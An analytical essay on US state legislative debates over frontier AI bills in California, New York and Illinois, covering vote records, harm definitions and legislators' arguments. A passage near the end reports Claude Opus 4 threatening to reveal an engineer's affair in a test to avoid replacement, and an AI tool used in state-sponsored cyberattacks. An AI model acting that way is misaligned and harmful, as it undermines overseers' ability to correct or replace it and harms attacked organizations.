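# How state legislators argue about catastrophic AI risk in hearings and floor debates

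## The bills, the chambers and the record of what was said

Since 2024, several US state legislatures have debated bills about the most powerful AI systems and the disasters they might cause or help someone cause. California went first. Its governor vetoed one bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one in 2025. New York passed a bill in 2025 and Illinois passed one in 2026. Congress had enacted nothing comparable when the states acted, so much of the public argument among American lawmakers about AI companies' obligations to others has taken place in those three states' legislatures.

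A frontier model is one of the most powerful AI models of its time. Because "powerful" is hard to define in a statute, the bills mostly rely on the amount of computation used to train the model, usually more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), sometimes together with the cost of training. A frontier bill is a state bill that puts safety duties on the developers of such models in order to prevent very large harms. The legal term for those harms varies from "critical harm" in California's first bill to "catastrophic risk" in its second, but both terms combine certain kinds of event with a number of casualties or dollars of damage. All of these bills could be subject to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

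In most states, the sponsor of a bill is the legislator who carries it. California calls that person the author and uses "sponsor" for an outside group that promotes the bill, which is better called a sponsoring organization. In the session of August 28, 2024, transcribed in *Assembly Floor* (2024) by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, Assembly Member Al Muratsuchi mentioned meeting "one of the sponsors of the bill". He almost certainly meant an advocacy group rather than a colleague.

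### The four bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the bill required a developer to be able to shut a model down completely, and to have a written safety and security protocol, before training began. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would "cause or materially enable" a critical harm. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general, who could sue, and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to check on customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and provided for a public computing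 cluster called CalCompute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

SB 1047 changed between the spring debates and the version he vetoed. An earlier version created a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and required developers to certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. The final version dropped the division and replaced the certification with a statement of compliance to the attorney general. The test for a model changed from whether it "can" cause or enable a critical harm to whether it "will" cause or "materially" enable one. The start date for audits moved up from 2028 to 2026. The final digest omits an earlier duty to publish uniform prices for access to models and computing, which one sponsoring organization had praised as a help to small firms. A critic in April and a supporter in August could therefore contradict each other while both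 describing the bill accurately, so any quotation from the debates needs its date.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to propose a framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on the group's work. Its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, lists those duties as writing and following protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publishing transparency reports about new models, and reporting regularly to the state. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and revives CalCompute. It does not ban the release of dangerous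 models or require outside audits. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computation for frontier models. It required them to publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, which is common practice in Albany. The 2026 amendments brought most of the act close to SB 53, removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum fines, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation. The long New York floor debate of 2025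 was therefore about a stricter law than the one now in place.

The last of these laws came from Illinois, where Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in Chicago on July 6, 2026. Its drafters modeled it on the California and New York measures, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). It goes beyond them by requiring developers to undergo an independent audit of their safety practices every year, the feature that *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) singled out. SB 1047 had included this requirement, but SB 53 left it out.

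| Bill and sponsor | Who is covered | Main duties | Fate | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (Wiener) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Shutdown capability, safety protocol, no release at unreasonable risk, yearly audit, incident reports | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Senate 32–1; Assembly 48–16; Senate again 30–9 |
| SB 53, California (Wiener) | Mainly developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Published risk framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Signed September 29, 2025 | Senate 37–0; Assembly 59–7; Senate again 29–8 |
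| RAISE Act, New York (Bores, Gounardes) | As passed: developers with over $100 million in computing costs for frontier models | As passed: safety protocol, 72-hour incident reports, no deployment at unreasonable risk | Signed December 2025, amended 2026 | Senate 58–1; Assembly 119–22 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Large developers of frontier models | Risk reporting, yearly independent audit | Signed July 6, 2026 | Passed with broad support (Edinger) |

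Each of the California bills has two Senate votes because the Assembly amended it and the Senate then had to agree to the changes, a step called concurrence. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a legislative tracker's history of the bill, dates SB 53's 37–0 vote to May 28 and its 29–8 vote to September 13, with several rounds of amendment in between. In May the bill consisted of whistleblower protections and CalCompute. In July, Wiener added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The 37–0 vote therefore doesn't show unanimous support for regulating catastrophic risk, because most of that regulation was not yet in the bill.

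### What the Assembly vote on SB 1047 was

The California Assembly voted 48–16 for SB 1047, although some published accounts give the vote as 48–15 or 49–15. The *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the official record of roll calls, names all 48 ayes and 16 noes, in an edition that the clerks corrected three weeks later. Thirteen other members had answered the roll call that morning but are on neither list.

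Counts of the Assembly's vote on SB 1047 can be confusing because members may add their votes later in the day, as long as the result stays the same. In the transcript, the presiding officer, Jim Wood, calls on members to vote eight times, where three calls were enough for most bills that day. He then closes the roll and announces "Ayes: 41; noes: nine." Those 41 ayes were exactly the number a bill of this kind needs in the 80-seat Assembly. Members later added seven ayes and seven noes, making the recorded vote 48–16. They also added votes to AB 310, a routine bill about state hospitals, for which Wood announced 42–0 and the Journal has 74–2.

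A count of 48–15 could be the tally shortly before the last no vote came in. The 49–15 figure is more likely a reporting error than a count taken before a member switched from aye to no. One such switch would change 49–15 to 48–16, but the clerks record switches by name, as they did for Jacqui Irwin on another bill the same afternoon, and there is no such entry under SB 1047.

Provisional vote totals also appear in official papers. An analysis of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), gives the Assembly vote as 45–7, with a note that the roll call was not yet available. The final total was 59–7, so quoting the analysis alone undercounts the bill's supporters by fourteen.

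### How each chamber talks

At a committee hearing, a small group of legislators hears witnesses, questions them and votes on whether a bill advances. In California, each side normally gets two main witnesses, who speak for a few minutes each. Everyone else may give only a name, an organization and a position. Committee members then question the bill's author and the main witnesses. Most of the real exchange happens at this stage, because members can ask again if the author gives a weak answer.

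A floor debate takes place before the whole chamber, just before it votes. In California, members hardly debate. They rise, make a statement and ask for an aye or a no. In the Assembly, a senator's bill needs an Assembly member to present it, so someone other than its author may defend it. Steve Bennett presented SB 1047 while Wiener looked on. Four others spoke: Devon Mathis, Wood (who handed over the chair to do so), Rick Chavez Zbur and Muratsuchi. All four supported the bill, and none asked Bennett a question. The members who voted no did not speak. Judging by the Journal's notes on who was presiding, the item took about 15 minutes.

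Bennett nevertheless spent his closing speech on objections that nobody had raised on the floor. He ran through them at a sentence or two apiece:

- The bill would stifle innovation and favor the largest companies.
- It would impose unreasonable liability on developers, in terms too vague to follow.
- It would in effect ban open-source models, which in these debates means models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify.
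- The state should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models.
- The matter belonged to Washington.

Opponents had made their case elsewhere, in letters and in private. Wood said openly that colleagues "have been lobbied" to wait for the federal government. The speech is a fair guide to the frames in use, meaning the ways of presenting an issue that select what is at stake. But it is second-hand evidence of what opponents argued, because a supporter chose the wording of every objection.

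The brevity was partly due to the calendar. It was one of the last days of the session, and about 100 bills had come back from the Senate that morning. But California's rules allow a longer floor debate when members want one. Later that afternoon, at least a dozen Assembly members argued for or against AB 1840, on home-loan assistance for undocumented immigrants, in a somewhat heated debate.

The New York Assembly works differently. A member asks the sponsor to yield, and if the sponsor agrees, the two go back and forth, often about hypothetical cases and the meaning of single phrases in the text. Bores answered questions this way for about 90 minutes on the RAISE Act. Members can also briefly explain their votes during the vote. The back-and-forth makes New York's debate the better place to find arguments followed through to a second or third reply, and in it the sponsor had to say what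 the bill would not do.

Illinois falls between the two. As in New York, a member on the floor may ask whether the sponsor will yield and then question the sponsor, but the House sorts bills into classes of debate, from short to unlimited, that set how many members may speak and for how long. In committee, members of the public can file electronic witness slips that record them as proponents or opponents, whether or not they testify. The slips don't include reasons, so a large number of them is evidence of organization more than of argument.

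These differences make simple comparisons risky. Counting how often legislators in each state said "innovation" or "catastrophe" would mostly measure how long the sponsor spent on the floor. A California floor speech is usually prepared, so it is good evidence of which phrases a member thought would persuade colleagues, while an answer under questioning in Albany is better evidence of what a sponsor believed the bill did.

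### The record and its faults

The Assembly Journal records motions, votes and the names of presiding officers, but not speeches. Those are available on video and in transcripts that CalMatters publishes on its Digital Democracy site. The transcripts are searchable and mostly readable, but their mistakes look like those of speech-recognition software. For example, "Ayes 57, noes two" appears as "eyes 57 knows to", and the number of noes on another bill is missing.

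Errors of this kind are easy to spot, but others could mislead. The transcript has Mathis saying "you have to put guide rails", where the *Los Angeles Times* reported "guardrails". The meaning hardly changes, but a search for "guardrails", the most common metaphor in these debates, would find Muratsuchi, who used it twice within minutes, and miss Mathis. Zbur credits a point to "Mark, our colleague from Ventura". The colleague was Steve Bennett, and it is unclear whether Zbur or the software got the name wrong. Members follow chamber etiquette by identifying one another by place (the Journal for that day notes a reminder from the chair), so a reader often has to work out who is answering whom.

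The most serious fault in the transcripts is attributing words to the wrong speaker. In the AB 1840 debate, the last sentence of Joe Patterson's speech, a request for a no vote, appears under the name of Wood, the presiding officer. The SB 1047 passage seems free of this error because the chair names the speaker before and after each speech, but those handovers are still worth checking. The labels beside the names don't help identify speakers. CalMatters marks Bennett as "Legislator" and both Mathis and Wood as "Person", though all three were voting members that day.

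The written record also contains errors. When a legislature amends a bill, the official digest shows deleted words struck through and new words beside them. On the CalMatters page for SB 1047, the strikethrough is missing in places, so the old and new wording run together. Audits begin on "January 1, 2028, 2026" and a model "can will cause" a critical harm. LegiScan gives one committee vote on SB 53 as 10–0 in its list of roll calls and 9–0 in its bill history.

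Committee analyses make up for some of this. Legislative staff write them before a hearing and quote letters from supporters and opponents. The spring 2024 analysis of SB 1047 lists some forty supporting organizations and nine opponents, all nine business or trade associations, and quotes whole paragraphs from each side. These excerpts are often the fullest statement of an argument that a witness later had two minutes to make. However, the letters address the bill as it stood that spring, and the lists of supporters and opponents grew through the summer.

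Both chambers of the New York legislature publish official transcripts of their sessions, and the Illinois constitution requires each house to keep a transcript of its debates and make it available to the public. Those transcripts should take precedence over secondary accounts, some of which mix paraphrase with direct quotation so that it is hard to tell the legislator's words from the summarizer's. California has no equivalent for its floor debates, so exact wording there has to be checked against the video.

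## What legislators mean by catastrophe

Legislators use "catastrophe" to mean at least three things. The first is a harm that the bill defines by kind of event and by size. The second is human extinction, or an AI system that people can no longer control. The third is a familiar harm, such as fraud or a teenager's suicide, that falls far below the size these bills require. Speakers switch between these meanings without saying so, sometimes within one answer. An objection that is fair against talk of extinction may not apply to the text of the bill.

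### What the bills count

The final text of SB 1047 listed four kinds of critical harm:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, created or used in a way that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a human who did the same thing would be guilty of a serious crime;
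- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The drafters did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". The last item could cover disasters that nobody had thought of, but it also left developers unsure where their duty ended.

The bill that New York's legislators passed in June 2025, as the State Senate published it, defined critical harm as at least 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through one of the same types of weapon, or through crimes by a model acting with little or no human intervention.

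SB 53 used the term "catastrophic risk" instead, and the other two states took over its definition. New York's amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois bill as it left the Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, use nearly identical wording. Both cover a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with making or releasing one of the weapons, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier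 AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note, calls the three states' legislation "substantially harmonized", and this definition is nearly the same in all three.

| Text | Casualties | Damage | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a loosely supervised model; comparable grave harms |
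| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Weapons; crimes by a model acting almost alone |
| SB 53, RAISE as amended, SB 315 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Weapons; cyberattacks or listed crimes by an unsupervised model; a model evading control |

News reports tend to reduce the definition to two figures. News From The States, covering SB 53 while it was pending, described incidents contributing to "the deaths of 50 or more people" or to damage above $1 billion. That summary omits serious injuries, which make the threshold much easier to reach, and the single-incident rule, which makes it harder. Ordinary harms fall outside the definition mainly because of the single-incident rule. Ten thousand separate scams do not add up to a catastrophic risk, however much money the victims lose, and neither do separate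 suicides. New York's amendment also excludes losses in share value, so a market panic could not reach the billion-dollar threshold through falling share prices alone.

The treatment of infrastructure changed more than the numbers did. SB 1047 covered a model that gave a human attacker precise instructions for taking down a power grid. The current definition does not mention critical infrastructure, and it counts a cyberattack only if the model conducts it with no meaningful human oversight. If a person blacked out a city using a model as a skilled assistant, the attack would apparently fall outside the definition, although a blackout is one of the supporters' favorite examples. For weapons, by contrast, the definition covers expert-level help to a person.

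The definition matters less than it did in 2024 because the bans on release are gone. It now mainly determines what a large developer must assess, write about and report. A company that misjudges what the definition covers is more likely to publish a deficient document than to release a model unlawfully.

### Defined harm, extinction and a death in the family

On the Assembly floor in August 2024, Rick Chavez Zbur read SB 1047's definition of critical harm aloud. Other supporters paraphrased it, usually in broader terms. At the committee hearing of June 18, 2024, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Wiener described the harm as a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon "or harm exceeding $500 million". Taken literally, that would include a factory fire that did enough damage. The bill counted damage of that size only if it came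 about in one of the ways the bill listed or through something comparably grave.

No one at the hearing objected to the definition of critical harm. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chaired the committee, remarked that no one had taken issue with it, as far as she had been told directly. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce, who opposed the bill, objected to the thresholds for covered models, the shutdown requirement and the liability, but not to the list of harms. Bauer-Kahan treated the list as common ground, a set of "things we don't want to happen". This was useful to Wiener, but the agreement was narrower than it sounded, because people can agree that a harm would be dreadful while disagreeing about how likely it is and whether the bill would make it less likely.

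Ari Kagan, who testified for Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of the bill, described the defined harms more vividly. Kagan spoke of the ability to "wipe out the electric grid" of California and to cause another global pandemic, and called these "risks that current models do not pose but the next generation may". Kagan said opponents wanted the state to wait for "an AI Chernobyl or Three Mile Island". Both accidents were catastrophes for the nuclear industry, but only Chernobyl was plainly a catastrophe for the people living nearby. It killed about thirty people within months and emptied whole towns, while Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time and cost about a billion dollars to clean up.

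In the August floor debate, Al Muratsuchi cited an "existential threat to humanity", which goes well beyond the harms the bills define. None of the four bills mentions extinction, but their thresholds set only a minimum level of harm, so extinction would meet them, as would a chemical release that injured 51 people. A member who fears extinction and a member who fears a blackout can therefore both have reason to vote for the same text. The language closest to Muratsuchi's concern came later, in a line about a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. Even then, this counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could lead to dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

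Speakers mixed the three meanings most clearly in an exchange on SB 53. At the hearing of September 11, 2025, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Diane Dixon, the Republican vice chair, asked Wiener for the worst scenario he had in mind. "What are we talking about that can destroy the human race," she said, and she asked what the bill could prevent. Wiener answered her question about extinction with defined harms: models that "want to create" nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and models that would make it easier to attack the banks or the power grid. He said these concerns came from the AI companies. He added that models had tried to get children to commit suicide, which was "catastrophic for that family" and "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill".

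The bill's text supports only part of the answer. The weapons fit its definition of catastrophic risk, although the definition covers a model that helps with a weapon and does not require the model to have any intent. Attacks on the grid and the banks fit only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so making an attack easier is not enough. A single suicide is not a catastrophic risk under the bill, and Wiener could have said so. It might still count as a "critical safety incident", which developers must also report. These incidents include a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. The definitions do not settle whether a chatbot that encourages a suicide is out of its developer's control, but that would be a strained reading.

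Dixon accepted Wiener's examples, including suicide. "I don't disagree," she replied, and moved on to a different objection, whether criminals would obey such a law. At the same hearing Adam Billen of Encode AI, another sponsoring organization, also turned to an ordinary kind of harm. He cited a letter in which the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had told a large AI developer that the industry was not where it needed to be on safety. The suicide of a young Californian after long conversations with a chatbot had helped prompt the letter. That death is reasonable evidence that a company can be careless, but it has no bearing on whether the company's model can help someone make a nerve agent.

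The Illinois legislators who carried SB 315 spoke of catastrophe without naming a specific event. Mary Edly-Allen, the Democratic senator who sponsored the bill, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to a press release from the Illinois Senate Democrats. Their later release, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, quotes her using the same words when the governor signed the bill. Daniel Didech, who carried it in the House, spoke of "the most catastrophic risks" to public safety, as Capitol News Illinois reported when that chamber passed it unanimously. These are prepared statements, and their vagueness is probably deliberate, because it lets listeners imagine whichever disaster seems most real to them. The word "preventable" also implies that safeguards can avert a catastrophe. SB 315 prescribes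 the topics a large developer's safety plan must cover but not how safe a model must be, so how well the law can prevent a catastrophe depends on the quality of the developer's own plan.

### The harm in waiting

Bauer-Kahan said in 2024 that her committee faced a choice between waiting "until the harm exists", which she called the current model, and trying to prevent harms so large that everyone in the room should want to prevent them. Jacqui Irwin, a fellow Democrat, had already told Wiener that many opponents thought the bill "premature before the risks are known" and asked him, "What do you think the harm is in waiting?"

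Wiener's answer can be set out as an argument with four premises, of which he stated three:

1. Legislators usually regulate technology too late. Companies urge them to do nothing until the harm has happened, "because then we'll know what the harm is", and some legislators are uneasy about the subject anyway.
2. Lateness has been costly. He called data privacy a "complete disaster" and said that with social media the attitude had been to "let it ride".
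3. Frontier AI is like privacy and social media in the respects that matter.
4. Acting early does damage only if the rules are heavy, and these were light.

Therefore the state should act now.

The first premise is hard to dispute as history. The second is plausible, but the example of privacy supports it less well than Wiener implied. California passed a broad privacy law in 2018, after years of visible abuses. The delay did harm, but it also let the drafters target practices they had seen.

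The argument depends mostly on its unstated third premise, and the comparison with social media both helps and hurts it. Social media did its harm gradually and visibly, and legislators could have stepped in at many points. A pandemic started with a model's help would give no such series of warnings. If the danger is real, the case for acting early is therefore stronger for AI than it was for social media, because the first disaster might kill thousands of people. But the comparison gives no reason to think the danger is real. With privacy and social media, people eventually knew what had gone wrong. Wiener's examples establish that legislatures are slow, which is a good reason to worry about acting too late if the danger is real.

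Wiener had some figures to support the fourth premise. Irwin asked what testing for catastrophic dangers involved, and Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and takes no position on legislation, told her it took "single-digit weeks" for the models then available. He estimated the cost at between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, a single-digit percentage of the cost of a $100 million training run. That is cheap insurance even against an unlikely disaster, but the estimate covered only testing, and SB 1047 required other measures as well.

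The opponents' better argument is that a rule written in ignorance may be the wrong rule and may be hard to repeal. Two Republicans put this in almost the same words. Joe Patterson told Wiener in 2024, "We just don't know what we don't know," and Dixon began her questions in 2025 with a similar line. Supporters also say that little is known, but they conclude that the state should take precautions. Because both sides start from the same ignorance, the choice between them depends on whether waiting would produce the missing knowledge without unacceptable harm.

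The later bills are easier to defend than SB 1047 against the objection that legislators should wait until they know more about the risks. They require developers to report incidents and summarize their risk assessments, which produces some of that knowledge. New York's amended act also requires a new state office, from January 2028, to report every year on the incidents it has reviewed and recommend any changes to the law. If the risks turn out to be slight, the reports should help show it. SB 1047's central provision, a ban on releasing dangerous models, depended on a judgment about the danger that nobody in 2024 could make with much confidence.

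Wiener gave Dixon another reason not to wait. If the state did nothing and something went "badly awry", he said, the public reaction could squelch innovation. Kagan's nuclear examples fit this point better than they fit the casualty thresholds, because Three Mile Island hurt almost no one but badly damaged the prospects of nuclear power in the United States.

### Eighty-seven passengers, the Terminator and the fashion industry

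In New York, members could question the bill's sponsor, and in June 2025 they questioned the idea of catastrophe more closely than anyone did on the California floor. Jake Blumencranz, a Republican from Long Island, challenged the bill's threshold for critical harm. He said that if a model took down a plane with 87 passengers, the bill would not count it as a critical harm, but it would count a crash that killed 110 people. Bores, the sponsor, replied that the common law already dealt with liability after the fact. He said the bill was for the "most extreme cases", which developers should plan and test for in advance, and "we had to draw the line somewhere." Blumencranz responded, "So it's not arbitrary, but it's a little arbitrary."

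He was right that 87 deaths would fall short of the threshold, but this matters less than he suggested, because any threshold would exclude some plane crash with slightly too few deaths. In 2026, New York showed that the threshold could be changed by adopting California's figure of more than 50 deaths, which such a crash would meet.

Bores could also have given a stronger reply. The developer's duties apply to a risk, before any crash, and nobody testing a model knows how many people would be aboard. A model that could bring down a plane carrying 87 people could bring down one carrying 110, so a developer would have to plan for that risk under either threshold. The number makes a real difference only after an event, when someone must decide whether it was the kind the law covers. The amended act partly closes that gap too. If a developer lost control of a model and a passenger was hurt, the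 developer would have to report it, because the act sets no minimum number of people harmed for that kind of incident.

His appeal to the common law is the weaker part of his argument. If courts can be trusted to deal with 87 deaths after the fact, it is not obvious why they can't deal with 110. The natural answer is that lawsuits stop working when the harm is so large that no company could pay the damages and no payment would repair the loss. That would be a reason for a threshold based on what developers can pay, and the billion-dollar threshold is closer to that than the hundred-person one.

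Daniel Norber, another Long Island Republican, worried that the bill would frighten people. He said people had wondered since the infancy of AI whether it would end in "a Terminator 2 scenario" or in the best thing that ever happened to humanity, and that the bill should not scare anybody. Yet the state was now "admitting that we need to protect ourselves" from threats such as biological warfare. He also asked whether existing federal agencies could do the job, which Bores called a "great question for whichever party is currently controlling these agencies." That reply did not address the worry about fear. Bores came closer to answering it with other members, when he repeatedly described the bill as planning for extreme cases. States often plan for floods and epidemics without predicting that one is imminent. In Illinois, developers' incident reports go to the state's emergency management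 agency, where such planning is routine.

The amended act is also worded cautiously. Its findings state only that "there is concern" that, unless developers take care, advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. Norber's complaint applies more to speeches like Muratsuchi's, which warn of an existential threat without indicating how likely it is. Even there, the complaint is about how the risk is presented, which has no bearing on whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

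Lester Chang, a Brooklyn Republican, expected large companies to sell AI to consumers and businesses, and he could see it being used in fashion and animation. "But I don't see deaths," he said. The only danger he saw was "scamming and stealing our secrets and money". Bores answered that he was more concerned about bioterrorism and looked forward to what AI would do for cyber defense.

Chang was reasoning from the companies' intentions, but the bill is mostly about harms they don't intend, such as a customer using a model to kill people or a model doing something its developer never wanted. Bores was therefore right to shift the discussion from the seller to the misuse. Chang's example is also somewhat ironic, because the definition New York later adopted lists theft by false pretense, so a model that ran an unsupervised fraud costing more than a billion dollars in one incident would count.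 Still, his doubt is the most serious of the three because it is about probability. Blumencranz and Norber could both be answered from the text of the bill, but answering Chang would take evidence, which mentioning bioterrorism doesn't provide.

### The evidence for the risk

In 2024 supporters could offer sceptics like Chang little except appeals to authority. Wiener told the June hearing that some of the inventors of modern AI supported his bill, and that the large companies had agreed to evaluate their models for such dangers. Kagan conceded that existing models did not pose the risks in question. No supporter could point to a mass-casualty event caused by a model, and Irwin's premise that the risks were not yet known was fair at the time.

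A year later, the New York sponsors cited findings about actual systems. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) pointed to the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of experts, and to OpenAI's finding about the help its models could give with known biological threats. In July, Gounardes and Bores (2025) cited a warning from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant". They wrote that "Sam Altman is right" and that the time to prevent catastrophe was now.

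A warning from Altman is hard to weigh as evidence because he knows more than most people about what his company's models can do, but he also gains when people think of them as powerful. Test results are better evidence, and companies' behavior is better still when it requires them to give something up. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used before because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That falls well short of showing that the model would help them, but it is also far from Kagan's statement, eleven months earlier, that current models did not pose such risks. It concerns exactly the expert-level assistance that the later bills describe. Such tests can't establish how many people would try to make these weapons, or how many would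 fail at the laboratory work, which no model can do for them by giving advice.

As an example of loss of control, Bores told another member, Michael Novakhov, that models sometimes resist being shut down, to the point of blackmailing their developers. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported similar behavior in a test set in a fictional company. Claude Opus 4 learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and it often threatened to reveal the affair. The testers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. The result is evidence that a model can behave this way, but poor evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use. The amended New York act handles this distinction rather well, because it requires developers to report a model that uses deception to subvert its controls only when this happens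 outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Cyberattacks are now the least hypothetical of the feared catastrophes. At another California hearing, recorded by CalMatters, the witness John Lindsay welcomed a state program for AI cyber defense that Newsom had announced the same day. He urged legislators to prepare for AI-enabled threats while making sure that trusted defenders could use the same advanced tools. Bores had expressed a similar hope to Chang. In November 2025 Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool against about thirty organizations, and that the AI did most of the work. This is far stronger evidence for supporters' fears about banks and power grids than anything they could cite in 2024. But human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, so under the definition that three states have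 now adopted, a similar attack might not count as a catastrophic risk even if it did more than a billion dollars in damage.

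## "Common-sense guardrails" and "light touch"

Sponsors of frontier AI bills tend to describe an enormous danger and then ask for very little regulation. When Steve Bennett opened the Assembly debate on SB 1047 in August 2024, he told members that AI could cause "serious problems that are beyond our ability to even imagine" and that the bill was "the lightest touch you could possibly come up with". In closing, he asked how they could refuse "even a little light touch" when the risk was so large.

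Describing the danger as grave and the duty as modest works on members who think the danger is remote, because they hear that precautions would be a small burden, and on members who dislike regulation, because they hear that the stakes are exceptional. But a duty so light that no company should mind it may also be too weak to prevent a disaster.

### Spoken words and press-release words

Legislators used the phrase "light touch" when speaking to one another. Wiener used it six times at the committee hearing of June 18, 2024, according to the CalMatters transcript. He even applied it to the Frontier Model Division, the state office proposed in that version of the bill, because he had accepted an amendment that required developers to consider the office's guidance but did not require them to follow it. On the Assembly floor ten weeks later, CalMatters recorded Rick Chavez Zbur calling the bill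 "a very light touch" and Jim Wood calling it "modest". Devon Mathis, the only Republican who spoke, wanted big tech to play by "some kind of a rule. Not a lot, but something."

Supporters of SB 1047 used "common sense" mostly in the press. At the June hearing Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of the sponsoring organization Encode Justice, asked for "common sense AI safety standards", but no legislator used the words about the bill there or in the August floor debate. The full phrase comes from *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, which said developers would have to adopt "common-sense guardrails". In the release Wiener also called the bill a "light touch, commonsense measure", a line that Fortune (2024) repeated. (The release gives the vote as 49–15, which may be the source of that mistaken count.) The same release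 has Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, supporting the bill because the risks call for "legislation with real teeth". Wiener was reassuring companies, and Hinton the people who feared them, but it is hard to see how both descriptions could be entirely right.

Both supporters and opponents of AI bills use the word "guardrails". Al Muratsuchi used it on the California floor. On the night New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, Bores posted that it was "for the first time requiring basic guardrails for frontier AI", a message reprinted in O'Donnell Solutions' *Monday Morning Memo* (2025). The radio program Capitol Pressroom used the word to introduce its interview with him, *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025). Among opponents, Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology trade association, complained in May 2026 that Illinois's SB 315 would make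 auditors judge AI safety without "clear regulatory guardrails", according to Schweikert's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026).

Both sides can easily use the word "guardrails", so a listener learns little from it about what the law should require. But drivers touch a real guardrail only when they are about to go off the road, which suggests a law that restricts developers only when they are about to do something dangerous. SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model fits that image, because it would have stopped only the developer of such a model. The duty to write and publish safety documents fits less well, because it falls on every large developer whether or not its model is dangerous.

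### Seatbelts and gun makers

The best-known comparison in New York's debate comes from a press release, in which Gounardes asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car "with no seatbelt or airbags", and why they would then let the child use a powerful AI without basic safeguards. McKay, in *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*, reported that Gounardes said this on the Senate floor. However, the official transcript, New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), contains his whole speech explaining his vote, with no mention of seatbelts.

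In the chamber, he told senators he was not talking about "your chatbots or using ChatGPT to get you an answer" but about the most expensive systems, built with the most computing power. The speech therefore excluded the kind of user the press release described, a child using AI. The speech is closer to the bill, which was about weapons and large-scale crime, but his distinction is technically shaky because popular chatbots run on frontier models.

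The seatbelt analogy works well on cost, because a seatbelt adds little to the price of a car and few people now regard it as a burden on the car industry. It is weaker in two other ways. A seatbelt protects the person in the car, while the RAISE Act was mainly meant to protect people who might never use the model. A seatbelt is also a known device with measured benefits. Nobody in 2025 could name the equivalent for a frontier model, which is why the act left each company to write its own safety plan. A closer comparison would be a law requiring carmakers to crash-test their cars and publish their methods.

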